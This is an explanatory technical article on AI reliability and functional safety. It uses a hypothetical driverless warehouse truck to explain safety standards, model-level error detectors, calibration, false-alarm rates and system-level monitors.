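# AI reliability and functional safety: monitoring, roll-back to earlier model versions and layered mitigation

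## AI reliability and functional safety: two views of the same failure

AI reliability and functional safety are two engineering disciplines that deal with wrong AI outputs in machines. AI reliability concerns whether a trained model's outputs are correct, whether they stay correct when something disturbs the input, whether the model estimates its own uncertainty realistically, and whether some mechanism catches the remaining errors. Functional safety concerns protecting people and property from harm when a system malfunctions or fails. Engineers developed it for relays, valves and control software, long before neural networks were used to steer vehicles.

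Both disciplines apply to any machine that acts on a model's output. A *model-level detector* uses the model's inputs, internal values or outputs to flag a probable error. A *system-level monitor* operates outside the model and checks a sensor for faults, tests whether an output is plausible or enforces a time limit. Both are forms of *functional monitoring*, which checks during operation whether the function still works as intended. A flag prevents harm only if it triggers a *mitigation*, such as braking, handing control to a person or returning to an earlier version of the model (*roll-back*). Any of these protections can fail, so designers combine several. They must also account for *common-cause failure*, in which several layers fail for the same reason.

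### A truck and a reflective suit

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, a warehouse operator runs 50 driverless trucks. Each truck detects people with one camera and a neural network that processes 20 images a second. At 2 metres per second, it travels 10 centimetres between images. Each truck completes 100 missions a day, so the fleet completes 5,000. One morning a contractor walks into an aisle wearing a reflective suit of a kind absent from the training images. The suit reflects the truck's light into the camera, and the network classifies the aisle as clear, so the truck keeps going and hits her.

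A reliability engineer starts from the image, for which the network's output was "free aisle" when it should have been "person". The engineer asks whether the developers intended the network to cope with such suits, how often it errs on similar clothing, and whether its confidence score dropped. If the contractor was in view from 6 metres away, the network misclassified 60 images over three seconds. Those images were nearly identical, so whatever caused the error in one would also affect the others. If the errors were independent, a miss rate of one in ten per image would make the odds of 60 misses in a row 1 in 10⁶⁰.

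A safety engineer starts from the injury and works backwards. A heavy vehicle moved towards a person, and nothing stopped it. At first, he cares less about whether the cause was the suit, a dirty lens or a crashed process than about the fact that a single wrong output was enough to hurt someone. He will want a second sensor, a contact bumper, or a lower speed in aisles that people share with trucks. His colleague will want better training data and a detector for strange inputs. Both views of the accident are correct, and neither engineer's remedies replace the other's.

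### What belongs to the AI

Dividing the work between them requires deciding where the AI ends. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) offers a usable way to draw this boundary. The machine-learning model and its immediate pre-processing and post-processing form the *AI component*. In the truck, that means the network plus the code that scales the camera image and turns raw scores into a list of people. Everything around the component, from camera and control software to brakes and chassis, is the *surrounding system*. Poretschkin and colleagues call this the "embedding" and define it a little more narrowly, as the parts that directly affect how the component functions. In a self-driving car, they would include a consistency check on the pedestrian detector's outputs but not the route planner.

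The *application domain* is the set of inputs that can be expected in operation and that the developers intend the AI to process correctly. An input from outside it is an *out-of-distribution input*. The same image can be either, depending on how the domain is documented. If the operator wrote "people in any clothing" into the domain, the image of the contractor was a regular input and the network processed it incorrectly. If the domain covers "staff in company workwear", the image was an out-of-distribution input, no one could expect a correct output, and the failure was the lack of a detector for such inputs.

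Within these boundaries, Poretschkin and colleagues use reliability as an umbrella term for correctness, robustness, uncertainty estimation and the interception of errors. Classical engineering defines reliability differently, as the probability that an item works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. With a constant failure rate λ, the probability of surviving to time t is R(t) = e^(−λt). A camera with a mean time to failure of 50,000 hours thus has about an 84 percent chance of surviving a year of continuous use. A trained network does not wear out. If nobody changes its parameters, it gives the same output for the same image however long it has been running. The truck's computer can therefore run for years without a failure in the classical sense even if the network never detects a reflective suit.

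AI reliability is therefore measured as a rate per input or per encounter, which has to be converted before it can be used in a safety calculation. Suppose that one mission in 50 brings a truck close to a person. The fleet then has 100 encounters a day, and a network that misses one person in 10,000 will miss somebody about every 100 days. How many of those people get hurt depends on factors the rate doesn't include, such as the truck's speed, its other sensors and whether the person steps aside.

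A system can therefore be reliable and still unsafe. If someone steps out from behind a rack one metre ahead, the truck hits them at about 1.4 metres per second even if the network detects them at once, because with a quarter-second delay and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1.5 metres to stop. The opposite also happens. A network that mistakes pallets in shiny film for people and halts the truck forty times a shift is unreliable. The stops will frustrate the operator, but a stationary truck rarely injures anyone.

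### Functional safety in IEC 61508

The basic international standard for functional safety is IEC 61508, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable electronic systems. The 2024 technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469) uses its vocabulary. *Harm* is physical injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and *safety* is freedom from intolerable risk, so some risk always remains. A *safety function* achieves or maintains a safe state of the equipment with respect to one specific hazardous event. A *safe state* is a state of the equipment with no intolerable risk. Poretschkin and colleagues require more of what they call a fail-safe state, which should keep damage as low as possible even if that means switching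 off the intended function.

For the truck, the hazard is a moving mass and the hazardous event is a person in its path. The safety function might be "stop the truck when a person is less than 3 metres ahead". The safe state is a standstill with the brakes on, and it is acceptable that the truck delivers nothing in that state.

IEC 61508 ranks the ways to reduce risk. Inherently safe design comes first, such as a truck too slow to injure anyone, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. Functional safety belongs to the second step. It is the part of overall safety that depends on protective functions working when needed. When those functions consisted of hardware, engineers worried mostly about random failures, such as a welded contact or a broken wire. Software made *systematic failures* a major concern. These have a deterministic cause, and only a change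 to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or documentation removes them.

A trained model fits this scheme badly because there is no complete specification to check it against. Nobody has written down, for example, what a person looks like to a camera. *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the identical Indian edition of the technical report, states that the choice of training data takes the place of a formal specification. Individual requirements are then only implicit in the data, so an inspector cannot trace a behaviour back to a written requirement. When the specification is vague, even the tolerable level of safety is hard to define, because the definition of the safety function depends on the specification.

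Remedies are also hard to isolate. In conventional safety software, engineers usually design each measure against a hazard so that they can test it separately. By contrast, if the developers of the truck's network add a thousand pictures of reflective suits to its training data, the retrained model may well recognise the suits, but the same pictures can also change how it responds to people who crouch or carry boxes.

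The model can err even when every part works as built. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, write that safety engineers used to look at malfunctions caused mainly by random hardware failures or design faults, including software bugs. Engineers could model how each component fails and trace the fault through the system to a dangerous action. The accident with the contractor has no broken part from which to start tracing. Rueß and Burton argue that this approach is too narrow for systems that learn and then act in open environments, because the environment can't be fully described, sensors give a noisy picture of it, and the learned functions meant to cope with the noise add more uncertainty.

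Under IEC 61508, missing the contractor seems to count as a systematic failure, because it has a deterministic cause, a gap in the training data, which a design change removes. This classification is less helpful for preventing such failures, since much of the established practice against systematic failures consists of checking a program step by step against its specification. ISO/IEC keep the concept of systematic failure and extend the list of countermeasures. They also acknowledge that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI at all, and that some forbid it.

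The automotive industry instead treats harm without a fault as a separate category. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with the *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has failed but the intended function, or its specification, is inadequate for the situation. Typical examples are a camera system blinded by a low sun and a network whose training data did not include a certain suit. The scope of ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on AI in road vehicles, lists output insufficiencies of AI elements alongside systematic errors and random hardware errors (iTeh Standards, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*). Neither document applies to warehouse trucks, but the reasoning can easily be extended to them.

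### Where the Fraunhofer catalog draws the line

The guideline by Poretschkin and colleagues is the AI Assessment Catalog of Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute for intelligent analysis and information systems. It appeared in German in July 2021 and in English in January 2023. Developers can use it to document an AI application, and assessors can use it to examine one. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. Each dimension is divided into risk areas. For each one, the user analyses the risk, sets criteria that are measurable where possible, lists the measures taken and argues that they are enough.

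Reliability has five risk areas. Three cover regular inputs, disturbed inputs and the estimation of uncertainty. A fourth, "intercepting errors at model level", covers inputs outside the application domain, which a detector should catch before anything acts on the output. The fifth covers change over time. Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish model drift from concept drift, and the difference matters for any later return to an old version. *Model drift* is a change in the model's behaviour through further training, such as retraining that spoils its recognition of crouching people. *Concept drift* is a change in the world or in the requirements that makes an unchanged model less suitable, such as a new supplier of workwear.

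"Functional safety" is a risk area in a separate dimension, safety and security, and its measures mainly concern the surrounding system. Yet Poretschkin and colleagues note that this risk area and the interception of errors at model level both involve monitoring the functional status, from opposite sides. As a rule of thumb, they divide the work by whether conventional methods can detect the problem. A dead camera can be diagnosed without machine learning, so it belongs to functional safety. But if a user speaks to a voice assistant in an unexpected language, conventional monitoring will usually miss the mismatch, and without a detector at model level the assistant may mistake the unknown words for an order and buy something. The contractor's suit resembles the voice assistant more than the dead camera. Choosing the reaction is part of functional safety, regardless of where the alarm comes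 from.

The catalog also grades how much protection an application needs. Its example of a medium need in the safety dimension is an AI application that moves goods in storage and can damage them. The medium grade applies only if the application cannot directly injure anyone, so trucks that share their aisles with people belong in the highest grade.

Functional safety in the catalog covers only risks from a malfunction or failure of the AI application. If a person runs in front of an autonomous vehicle and the AI detects them correctly, but the braking distance is still too long, Poretschkin and colleagues place this danger outside the risk area. The same applies to the person who steps out from behind the rack. This is a sensible limit for an assessment of AI, since any fault lies in the speed limit or the brakes. But an operator cannot conclude from a flawless assessment that the truck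 can stop in time, so someone other than the AI assessor has to check this.

The boundary of functional safety also differs from the automotive one. Poretschkin and colleagues count incorrect functioning as a malfunction, so the truck's failure to detect the contractor is a question of functional safety even though every part of the truck was intact. A car engineer would class that failure under SOTIF, and probably the braking distance too, as a weakness of the specification. Two experts who disagree about whether an accident "was a functional safety issue" may be using different conventions.

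### Three uses of AI, and the next standard

What functional safety demands of the network depends on the job it has. ISO/IEC distinguish three uses in TR 5469:

- AI inside a safety-related function. The network's output triggers the emergency stop.
- Conventional safety functions around equipment that AI controls. A laser scanner with fixed logic stops the truck, whatever the network outputs.
- AI as a tool for designing and developing safety functions. Engineers let a model generate test scenes for the scanner's logic.

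The hypothetical truck has one camera and no scanner, so its network performs the safety function itself, which is the most demanding of these arrangements. The report's finer grading puts this at usage level A1, where AI can make decisions automatically within a safety-relevant system. Level A2 covers AI that only performs diagnosis in such a system, as a model-level detector might. Level D, at the other end of the scale, covers AI separated well enough from the safety function that it cannot affect it.

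A second scale classifies the technology by whether it can follow existing functional safety standards. Class I can, and Class II can with additional methods. For Class III, no sufficient set of methods was known when the report appeared in January 2024. According to the report, deep learning models are likely to fall into Class II or III, so the truck maker will have extra work at best.

As a technical report, TR 5469 informs and recommends but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them. It began as a single document, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Requirements*, but that project ended at working-draft stage in May 2024. Since then the plan has had three parts: requirements, guidance and examples of application. According to the proposal for the guidance part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, a joint working group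 of the committees for AI and functional safety is writing the series, which keeps the three uses. DIN, the German standards body, lists the requirements part in *Artificial intelligence* as a project begun in February 2025, for use together with the applicable functional safety standards. The examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, were at committee-draft stage in spring 2026, and the period for votes and comments closed on 11 April.

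## How a detector at model level catches errors

While the truck is driving, its computer receives no confirmation that an image really shows a free aisle. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 publications, point out that correct answers are often unavailable in operation, so monitors have to estimate a model's performance from substitutes such as a change in the input data. A model-level detector likewise measures something that tends to change when the model errs, and it triggers a warning when the change is large enough.

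### From signal to alarm

For every image, the detector reads a *signal*, such as the values in one of the network's inner layers, and uses a formula to turn it into a single number, the *score*. It then compares the score with a *threshold* and raises an *alarm* if the score is on the wrong side. Which side is wrong depends on the formula. In *Monitizer* (2024), a software framework for building and comparing such detectors, a low score marks a suspicious input, so a higher threshold produces more alarms. When the score is a distance, a high score marks a suspicious input, so a higher threshold produces fewer alarms.

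Most researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs from the training data, while Poretschkin and colleagues use the term for inputs outside the application domain. If the domain is "people in any clothing", the contractor in her reflective suit is out-of-distribution only in the first sense, because no training image resembles her. Model-level detectors mostly use the training data as a stand-in for the domain, because a program can compare an image with stored images far more easily than with a sentence in a specification.

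### Distance from the training data

Before a neural network computes its answer, it turns the image into a long list of numbers, its *features*. Images that look alike to the network have similar features, so a detector can measure how far a new image lies from the images used in training. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, a study of detectors for overlooked people, included this nearest-neighbour method for comparison:

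1. Run the training images through the network, scale each list of features to length 1 and store the results as z₁, …, zₙ.
2. Do the same with the new image to get z.
3. Compute the distance ‖z − zᵢ‖ to every stored list and sort the distances.
4. Take the fifth-smallest distance as the score, and raise an alarm if it exceeds the threshold.

Using the fifth neighbour instead of the first means that one freak training image can't make a strange input look familiar.

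Searching through many thousands of stored lists takes time and memory. The *Mahalanobis distance* needs only the average μ of the training features and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly the features vary and how they vary together:

d(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

For a single feature, the score is the number of standard deviations between the image's value and the average. An image 30 units from the average scores 1.5 and hardly stands out if the standard deviation is 20 units, but it scores 10 if the standard deviation is 3 units.

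Some distance checks don't use the network at all. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) monitored a network that finds runways during landing by computing four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges. They fitted a statistical distribution to each property in the training images and flagged any new image with an extreme value for at least one property. Such a check might detect a reflective suit whose glare fills the picture, but it could miss the same suit ten metres away, where it covers a small part of the image and barely changes the average brightness.

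### Uncertainty

A classifying network produces one raw score aᵢ per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pᵢ = e^(aᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(aⱼ)

The largest of them is the network's confidence. The simplest uncertainty detector raises an alarm when the confidence falls below, say, 0.9. If the image of the contractor yields a raw score of 4 for "free aisle" and 1 for "person", the confidence in "free aisle" is about 0.95, and the detector raises no alarm. Softmax only compares the known classes with each other, so the confidence can be high even when the image fits neither of them well. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that neural networks commonly assign high confidence even to blatant misclassifications.

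Developers can correct exaggerated confidence afterwards through *calibration*. A network is well calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of the outputs it gives with 90 percent confidence are correct. The *expected calibration error* sorts the outputs into groups b by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

If 1,000 outputs have an average confidence of 95 percent and 880 of them are correct, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that group is 7 percentage points. A common remedy, *temperature scaling*, divides all raw scores by a constant T chosen on separate data. With T = 2, the confidence that the aisle is free drops from 0.95 to 0.82.

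That drop would trigger the alarm at 0.9, but so would many correct outputs whose confidence has also dropped. With two classes, temperature scaling never changes which images rank as the least certain, so a detector with a suitably adjusted threshold flags the same images as before. Calibration brings confidence in line with accuracy but doesn't make it better at separating right outputs from wrong ones. In the extreme case, a network that reports 90 percent for every image and is right nine times out of ten has a calibration error of zero, yet its confidence is useless as an alarm signal. This weakness shows up in the Brier score, which Poretschkin and colleagues also list. The score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the actual outcome. It is 0.09 for this network and would be 0 for one that predicted its own errors perfectly.

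A low average calibration error can also hide dangerous overconfidence about one group. Poretschkin and colleagues give the example of a system that is overconfident about people in bright clothes but still meets the overall requirement. If 100 of 10,000 test images show such people, and the system is 95 percent confident but only 50 percent accurate on those images, they add less than half a percentage point to the overall calibration error. Developers therefore have to test calibration separately for such groups.

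An *ensemble* provides a different kind of uncertainty signal. Developers train M networks for the same task, usually from different random starting points, and the detector computes both the average p̄ of their probabilities and the spread around it:

s² = (1/M) · Σ (pₘ − p̄)²

Five networks might put the probability of a person at 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.70. The average is 0.29 and the standard deviation s is also 0.29. If all five had given 0.29, the average would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero. A wide spread suggests that the training data don't determine how to classify such an image, while agreement on an intermediate value suggests that the image itself is ambiguous, perhaps because of steam or poor light. Using five networks takes more computing time, since the truck would have to run all of them 20 times a second. *Monte Carlo dropout* avoids training several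 networks by running one network several times with random parts switched off, but the repeated runs also take time.

### Disagreement between models or outputs

Besides comparing the members of an ensemble, which all do the same job, a detector can compare other models or outputs that should be consistent with each other. Poretschkin and colleagues mention models that view a scene through different sensors, and single models that learn several related tasks at once. The truck's network could list the people in the image and also estimate how many metres of aisle are clear. If the list is empty but the clear distance is only two metres, a pallet may be in the way, or the network may have overlooked a person.

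Zimmermann and colleagues developed a learned form of this comparison. Two models process the same image: YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, and DINO, a general-purpose image model trained without labels. An additional network translates their internal features into two lists of 64 numbers, u and v, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Training pushes the two lists together for images in which YOLOv8 found every person, and apart for images in which it missed someone. An image counts as safe only if s exceeds 0.843. Two random lists of 64 numbers almost always have a cosine near 0, so a nonsensical input should raise an alarm by default, whereas it can easily pass a confidence threshold.

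### Why most alarms are false

Three figures describe how well a detector performs. The *miss rate* is the share of errors that trigger no alarm, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless inputs that trigger one. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are justified. Precision also depends on how common errors are. If π is the share of inputs the detector should flag, c the share of those it catches and f the false alarm rate, then

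precision = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

One of the hypothetical trucks processes 72,000 images an hour. Suppose one in 10,000 is out of distribution, and the detector catches 95 percent of these with a false alarm rate of 1 percent.

| Images in one hour | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of distribution | 6.8 | 0.4 | 7.2 |
| Ordinary | 720 | 71,273 | 71,993 |

The truck gets about 720 false alarms an hour, one every five seconds, and fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are true. Catching more of the strange images hardly helps, because even if the detector caught all of them, only about 1 percent of its alarms would be true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,000. The rates in research are often much higher. Zimmermann and colleagues, for example, set their threshold so that 5 percent of safe images trigger an alarm,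 which would mean about one false alarm per second on the truck.

When failures are common, high precision can make a monitor look better than it is. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, monitored SWE-agent, a system in which a language model repairs software by searching files, editing them and running commands. They used recorded runs to map which actions follow which, and derived from this map a score that rises when the agent loops. With the alarm threshold at 0.957, every alarm was correct, but the monitor caught only 11.3 percent of the failing runs. At 0.750, it caught 85.2 percent, and 86.4 percent of its alarms were correct.

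The second result is weaker than it looks because 84.3 percent of all runs fail. An alarm on every run would have had a precision of 84.3 percent and missed no failures. The published figures imply that the lower threshold also flags around 70 percent of the successful runs. The strict threshold is more informative, and Cho and colleagues suggest it for automatic interventions such as resetting the agent. However, its record of no false alarms rests on few cases. If it comes from their held-out set of 400 runs, only about 63 of those succeeded, and no false alarms in 63 successful runs is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 5 percent.

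### Several alarms in a row

One remedy for false alarms is to react only when several successive images trigger an alarm. Suppose the truck waits for three. If each ordinary image had an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be one in a million, and the truck would stop for no reason about once every 14 hours. Waiting delays the reaction by a tenth of a second, in which the truck travels 20 centimetres.

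The images aren't independent, however, because the reflection on the floor that set off one false alarm is still there 50 milliseconds later. Suppose that each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. The 720 hourly false alarms then come in about 72 bursts averaging ten images, and 81 percent of the bursts last at least three images. The truck would stop for no reason 58 times an hour instead of once every 14 hours. The rule still helps because it removes single outliers, such as a flash of light, but measuring how much it helps requires recordings from the real warehouse.

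Correlation also changes the meaning of the miss rate. If the contractor is in view for 60 images and such images make up one in 10,000, the truck has an encounter like this about every eight hours. A miss rate of 5 percent could mean that the detector misses three of the 60 images in each encounter, which would be harmless, or that it misses all 60 images in one encounter out of 20. A test on single, shuffled images would give the same result in both cases, so the truck maker should count misses per encounter.

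### What the Fraunhofer catalog requires of a detector

Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers to decide first which inputs outside the application domain the detector must intercept, and then to assign a reaction to each kind. These decisions determine the detector's requirements, which cover at least reliability, response time, threshold and generalizability.

For reliability, developers choose a metric and an upper limit for failed detections. The catalog does not specify numbers, since a voice assistant and a warehouse truck can tolerate very different miss rates. Developers need to justify the threshold wherever normal operation passes gradually into failure. For example, when a camera lens slowly gathers dust, there is no natural point at which the image stops being usable.

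The time available for detection depends on the reaction that follows. The truck needs 1.5 metres to stop after an alarm. If a strange object becomes recognisable at a distance of 3 metres, the alarm must come within the first 1.5 metres. The truck covers that distance in 0.75 seconds, or 15 images, so a detector that needs a full second is too slow, however accurate it is.

In *REAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and speed of their monitor, ReAP, on a real robot. ReAP combines a detector, which estimates the risk of failure from the current camera image, with a predictor, which estimates the risk after the next movements that the robot's control model proposes. It raises an alarm if either risk crosses its threshold. The researchers set the thresholds using held-out successful runs. The robot succeeded in 60 percent of runs at folding cloth, 75 percent at stacking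 plates and 50 percent at picking up cubes. They scored the monitor by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone. It scored 0.713, 0.900 and 0.800 on the three tasks, a mean of 0.804, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The detector took 9.72 milliseconds per image, and the predictor added 14.09 milliseconds to the control model's 67.07. Either would fit into the truck's 50 milliseconds between images, but Liu and colleagues used an A800, a data-centre processor that a warehouse truck is unlikely to carry. They only recorded the alarms and let the robot continue, so the experiment doesn't show how many failures an intervention would have prevented.

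Simulations comparing two monitors, FIPER and ReAP, show why accuracy and speed need separate requirements. In one, FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than ReAP, 0.808 against 0.770. But its first alarm came, on average, 81 percent of the way through a failing run, compared with 33 percent for ReAP (counting missed failures as 100 percent). By then, the robot might already have dropped a plate.

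Generalizability concerns inputs that nobody listed in advance. Poretschkin and colleagues distinguish an open environment, such as a home where untrained people talk to a device, from a closed one, such as a machine on a conveyor belt. They note that unexpected inputs can occur even in a closed environment, because a person could be on the belt. They also warn that a detection method that works for one problem may not work for another, even a similar one.

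Two tests check these requirements. In the first, developers prepare images from outside the application domain and count how often the detector responds. The truck maker might photograph aisles full of smoke or a forklift lying on its side. Where the possible inputs are too varied to cover, Poretschkin and colleagues recommend adding data from a related application. This test is simple and necessary, but it includes only images that someone thought of.

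The extrapolation test gets around this by withholding some known data from training. Developers divide their data by some property, remove one part, retrain the network on the rest and then show the detector the removed part. The truck maker could remove all the people in high-visibility vests, retrain, and check whether the detector flags the vests. Further rounds could leave out people who crouch or carry boxes. If the detector flags nearly all of these removed examples, developers have some reason to expect that it would also have flagged a reflective suit.

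The expectation is still an extrapolation, because each round tests a newly trained network rather than the one in the truck, and the developers choose which groups to leave out. The result also loses value if they adjust the detector until it passes, because the left-out data is then no longer unknown to them. Poretschkin and colleagues require a record of all such adjustments and call for additional trials under real conditions where possible.

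### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Both tests reward a detector for recognising unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, objected that this is the wrong goal. What matters for safety is whether the output is wrong, and a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly or fail on a familiar one. They called the set of inputs that a model f processes correctly its *model scope*. With Ω(x) as the correct answer for an input x,

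D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}

An ideal monitor raises an alarm for every input outside this set and for no other. The set is specific to one model, so a retrained network needs a new monitor even if the application domain is unchanged.

Detecting unfamiliar images differs from detecting errors, as a test with photographs of animals and vehicles shows. The network classified 93.7 percent of the original photographs correctly, and 80.4 percent after Guérin and colleagues brightened them by a factor of two. A detector that rejected all the brightened photographs as unfamiliar would discard about four correct outputs for every error it stopped. Even on the original photographs, 6.3 percent of the outputs were wrong, and a detector for unfamiliar images is not designed to flag those. In experiments with 27 sets of unusual images, two network architectures and six monitors, Guérin and colleagues found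 that very good results at detecting unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety and don't show which monitor is best at finding errors. They advised removing misclassified images from the training data before fitting the monitor, so that it is not trained to accept them.

*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also defines a good monitor as one that rejects incorrect predictions and accepts correct ones, whether or not the input is unusual. Experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues strongly support this view in a safety setting. They took 2,693 everyday photographs with people in them and labelled a photograph unsafe if YOLOv8 missed at least one person. Three established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs ranked an unsafe photograph above a safe one in only 52 to 54 percent of cases, barely better than chance. The disagreement score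 did so in 92.9 percent of cases. When photographs rated unsafe by this score were rejected, YOLOv8 found 84.5 percent of the people in the remaining ones, up from 64.3 percent without any rejection.

The comparison is somewhat unfair, as Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge, because their method was trained on labelled failures and the other three only on safe images. A simpler method trained with the same labels reached 69.1 percent, so the labels alone don't explain the advantage. But the advantage shrinks on unfamiliar material. Across cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather, YOLOv8 found 34.2 percent of the people in the accepted images, compared with 29.1 percent without a monitor. (The paper's conclusion gives 85 percent for new domains too, but its results table contradicts this.) On sketches and handmade objects, the nearest-neighbour method did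 better. A detector trained on past failures works best on similar ones, and the contractor's suit was a new kind of case.

This is one reason to keep detectors for unfamiliar inputs. Another is that the evidence for safety may not cover such inputs. A truck maker that has tested the network only on company workwear has no grounds for trusting its output on a reflective suit, even if that output is correct. According to the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), monitoring in operation includes checking that the safety argument is still valid, and a detection can lead developers to retrain the model and revise that argument.

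Dario and colleagues gave each of three monitors a different task. The first checked whether the aircraft was in a position the engineers had designed the system for. The second examined the four image properties. The third stored the range of values that the network's internal features took when its outputs were correct, and flagged anything outside that range. The network made an error on 20.2 percent of 2,212 synthetic runway images. The precision in the last column is calculated from the published shares.

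| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected, as a share of all images | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position | 23% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Image properties | 20% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Internal features | 20% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 24% |

The monitors complement each other: together they catch about twice as many errors as the best one alone. But rejecting images at random would have caught an error in 20.2 percent of rejections. On these ordinary images, the checks of position and image properties hardly do better than random rejection, as Guérin and colleagues would have predicted.

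The results reverse on damaged images. When Dario and colleagues added strong noise, the network failed on 81.6 percent of the images. The monitor for image properties caught all of these errors, while the monitor for internal features caught only about 6 percent, because the noise had distorted the features it depends on. Under mild noise, the image-property monitor rejected practically all the images, although the network was still right on 68 percent of them. With one kind of blur at medium strength, which hardly changes brightness or colour, it caught only about 16 percent of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors of all three kinds still reject too many usable images for safety-critical systems.

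## How monitoring is shared between model and system

The surrounding system can use evidence that a model-level detector doesn't, such as a clock, the truck's position, the limits of human movement and measurements from other sensors. This lets it check a good deal without interpreting the image.

### What the surrounding system can check

*Sensor diagnosis* uses the raw image and the camera's status signals to check whether the image is usable. Poretschkin and colleagues suggest measuring defective pixels, for example. A frozen camera is harder to notice, because a frozen picture of an empty aisle is sharp, well lit and in the correct format. But two images from a moving truck are practically never identical pixel for pixel, so the system can detect a freeze by comparing each image with the previous one. Sensor diagnosis misses every error that the network makes on a technically sound image.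 The picture of the contractor in her reflective suit would probably pass, since some glare is normal in a warehouse.

The system needs only a clock to check a *time limit*. It records when the camera took an image and raises an alarm if the network's result arrives more than, say, 100 milliseconds later. Poretschkin and colleagues ask developers either to guarantee that the AI component always responds in time or to explain how the system copes when it doesn't. This check doesn't catch a wrong result that arrives on time, such as "free aisle" after 40 milliseconds when someone is standing there.

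In one of the catalog's examples, which involves both timing and content, an object detector may output more detections than the surrounding software can process in a reasonable time. If the truck's software compares every detected person with every other to remove duplicates, ten people require 45 comparisons and 400 people require 79,800. The system should therefore limit the number of detections and treat any excess as an alarm. Dropping the excess without an alarm would be dangerous because one of those detections might be a real person.

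A *plausibility test* accepts or rejects an output by comparing it with physical limits or earlier outputs. In the catalog, an AI application estimates a pedestrian's speed at 35 km/h, and this dubious figure triggers a check by a redundant unit. Checking is better than discarding the detection, because the "pedestrian" may be a cyclist, or a real pedestrian whose speed the model got wrong. The truck's system can also follow people from one image to the next. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 7.5 centimetres in 50 milliseconds, so a person four metres ahead can't have disappeared from an open aisle by the next image. This test would catch a network that detects the contractor only now and then, but not one that misses her in all 60 images, because 60 identical outputs of "free aisle" are consistent with each other.

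Comparing the network's output with an *independent sensor* gives the system more information. Poretschkin and colleagues describe a collision-avoidance system that evaluates distance and speed sensors separately from the AI component. If the truck's network outputs "free aisle" while a distance sensor measures an object two metres ahead, the system doesn't have to identify the object, because the truck should stop for both a person and a pallet. The comparison doesn't show which source is wrong, and it misses anything that neither detects. A second source also isn't always available. Dario and colleagues point out that computer vision often has no straightforward alternative to a neural network. A distance sensor can do only part of the network's job, since it can't tell a person from a pallet.

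In another of the catalog's examples, a device's optical recognition fails to detect glass, and pressure sensors stop the device when it meets resistance. This works for slow machines. At 0.3 metres per second, the truck would stop about 10 centimetres after contact, but at 2 metres per second it could travel up to 1.5 metres.

A distance sensor can also help limit the network's actions. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of the technical report describes a supervision function that keeps an AI system within a safe range of actions. With the truck's braking figures, the supervisor could allow speeds of up to 2 metres per second when the nearest object is 1.5 metres away, but only 1 metre per second at half a metre. The report warns that simple limits can be so restrictive that the AI just imitates the limiter, which removes the benefit of using AI.

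Finally, the system can check whether the machine is within its permitted operating conditions, which engineers call the *operational design domain*. These conditions can include places, times of day, weather and speeds. The truck's maker might permit three halls, a minimum brightness and a top speed of 2 metres per second. The monitor compares the measured position, light and speed with these limits and reports "inside" or "outside". It misses unusual events inside the limits, such as the contractor, who was in a permitted hall with the lights on. It also cannot check conditions that no sensor measures.

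### The rule of division

Under the catalog's rule of thumb, functional safety covers faults that conventional methods can detect, such as a failed camera. Faults they usually can't detect, such as a voice assistant being addressed in the wrong language, belong to the interception of errors at model level. The rule applies regardless of what causes the fault. In the glass example, the camera works but the AI component fails to recognize the obstacle. Functional safety still handles this because a pressure sensor can detect the obstacle.

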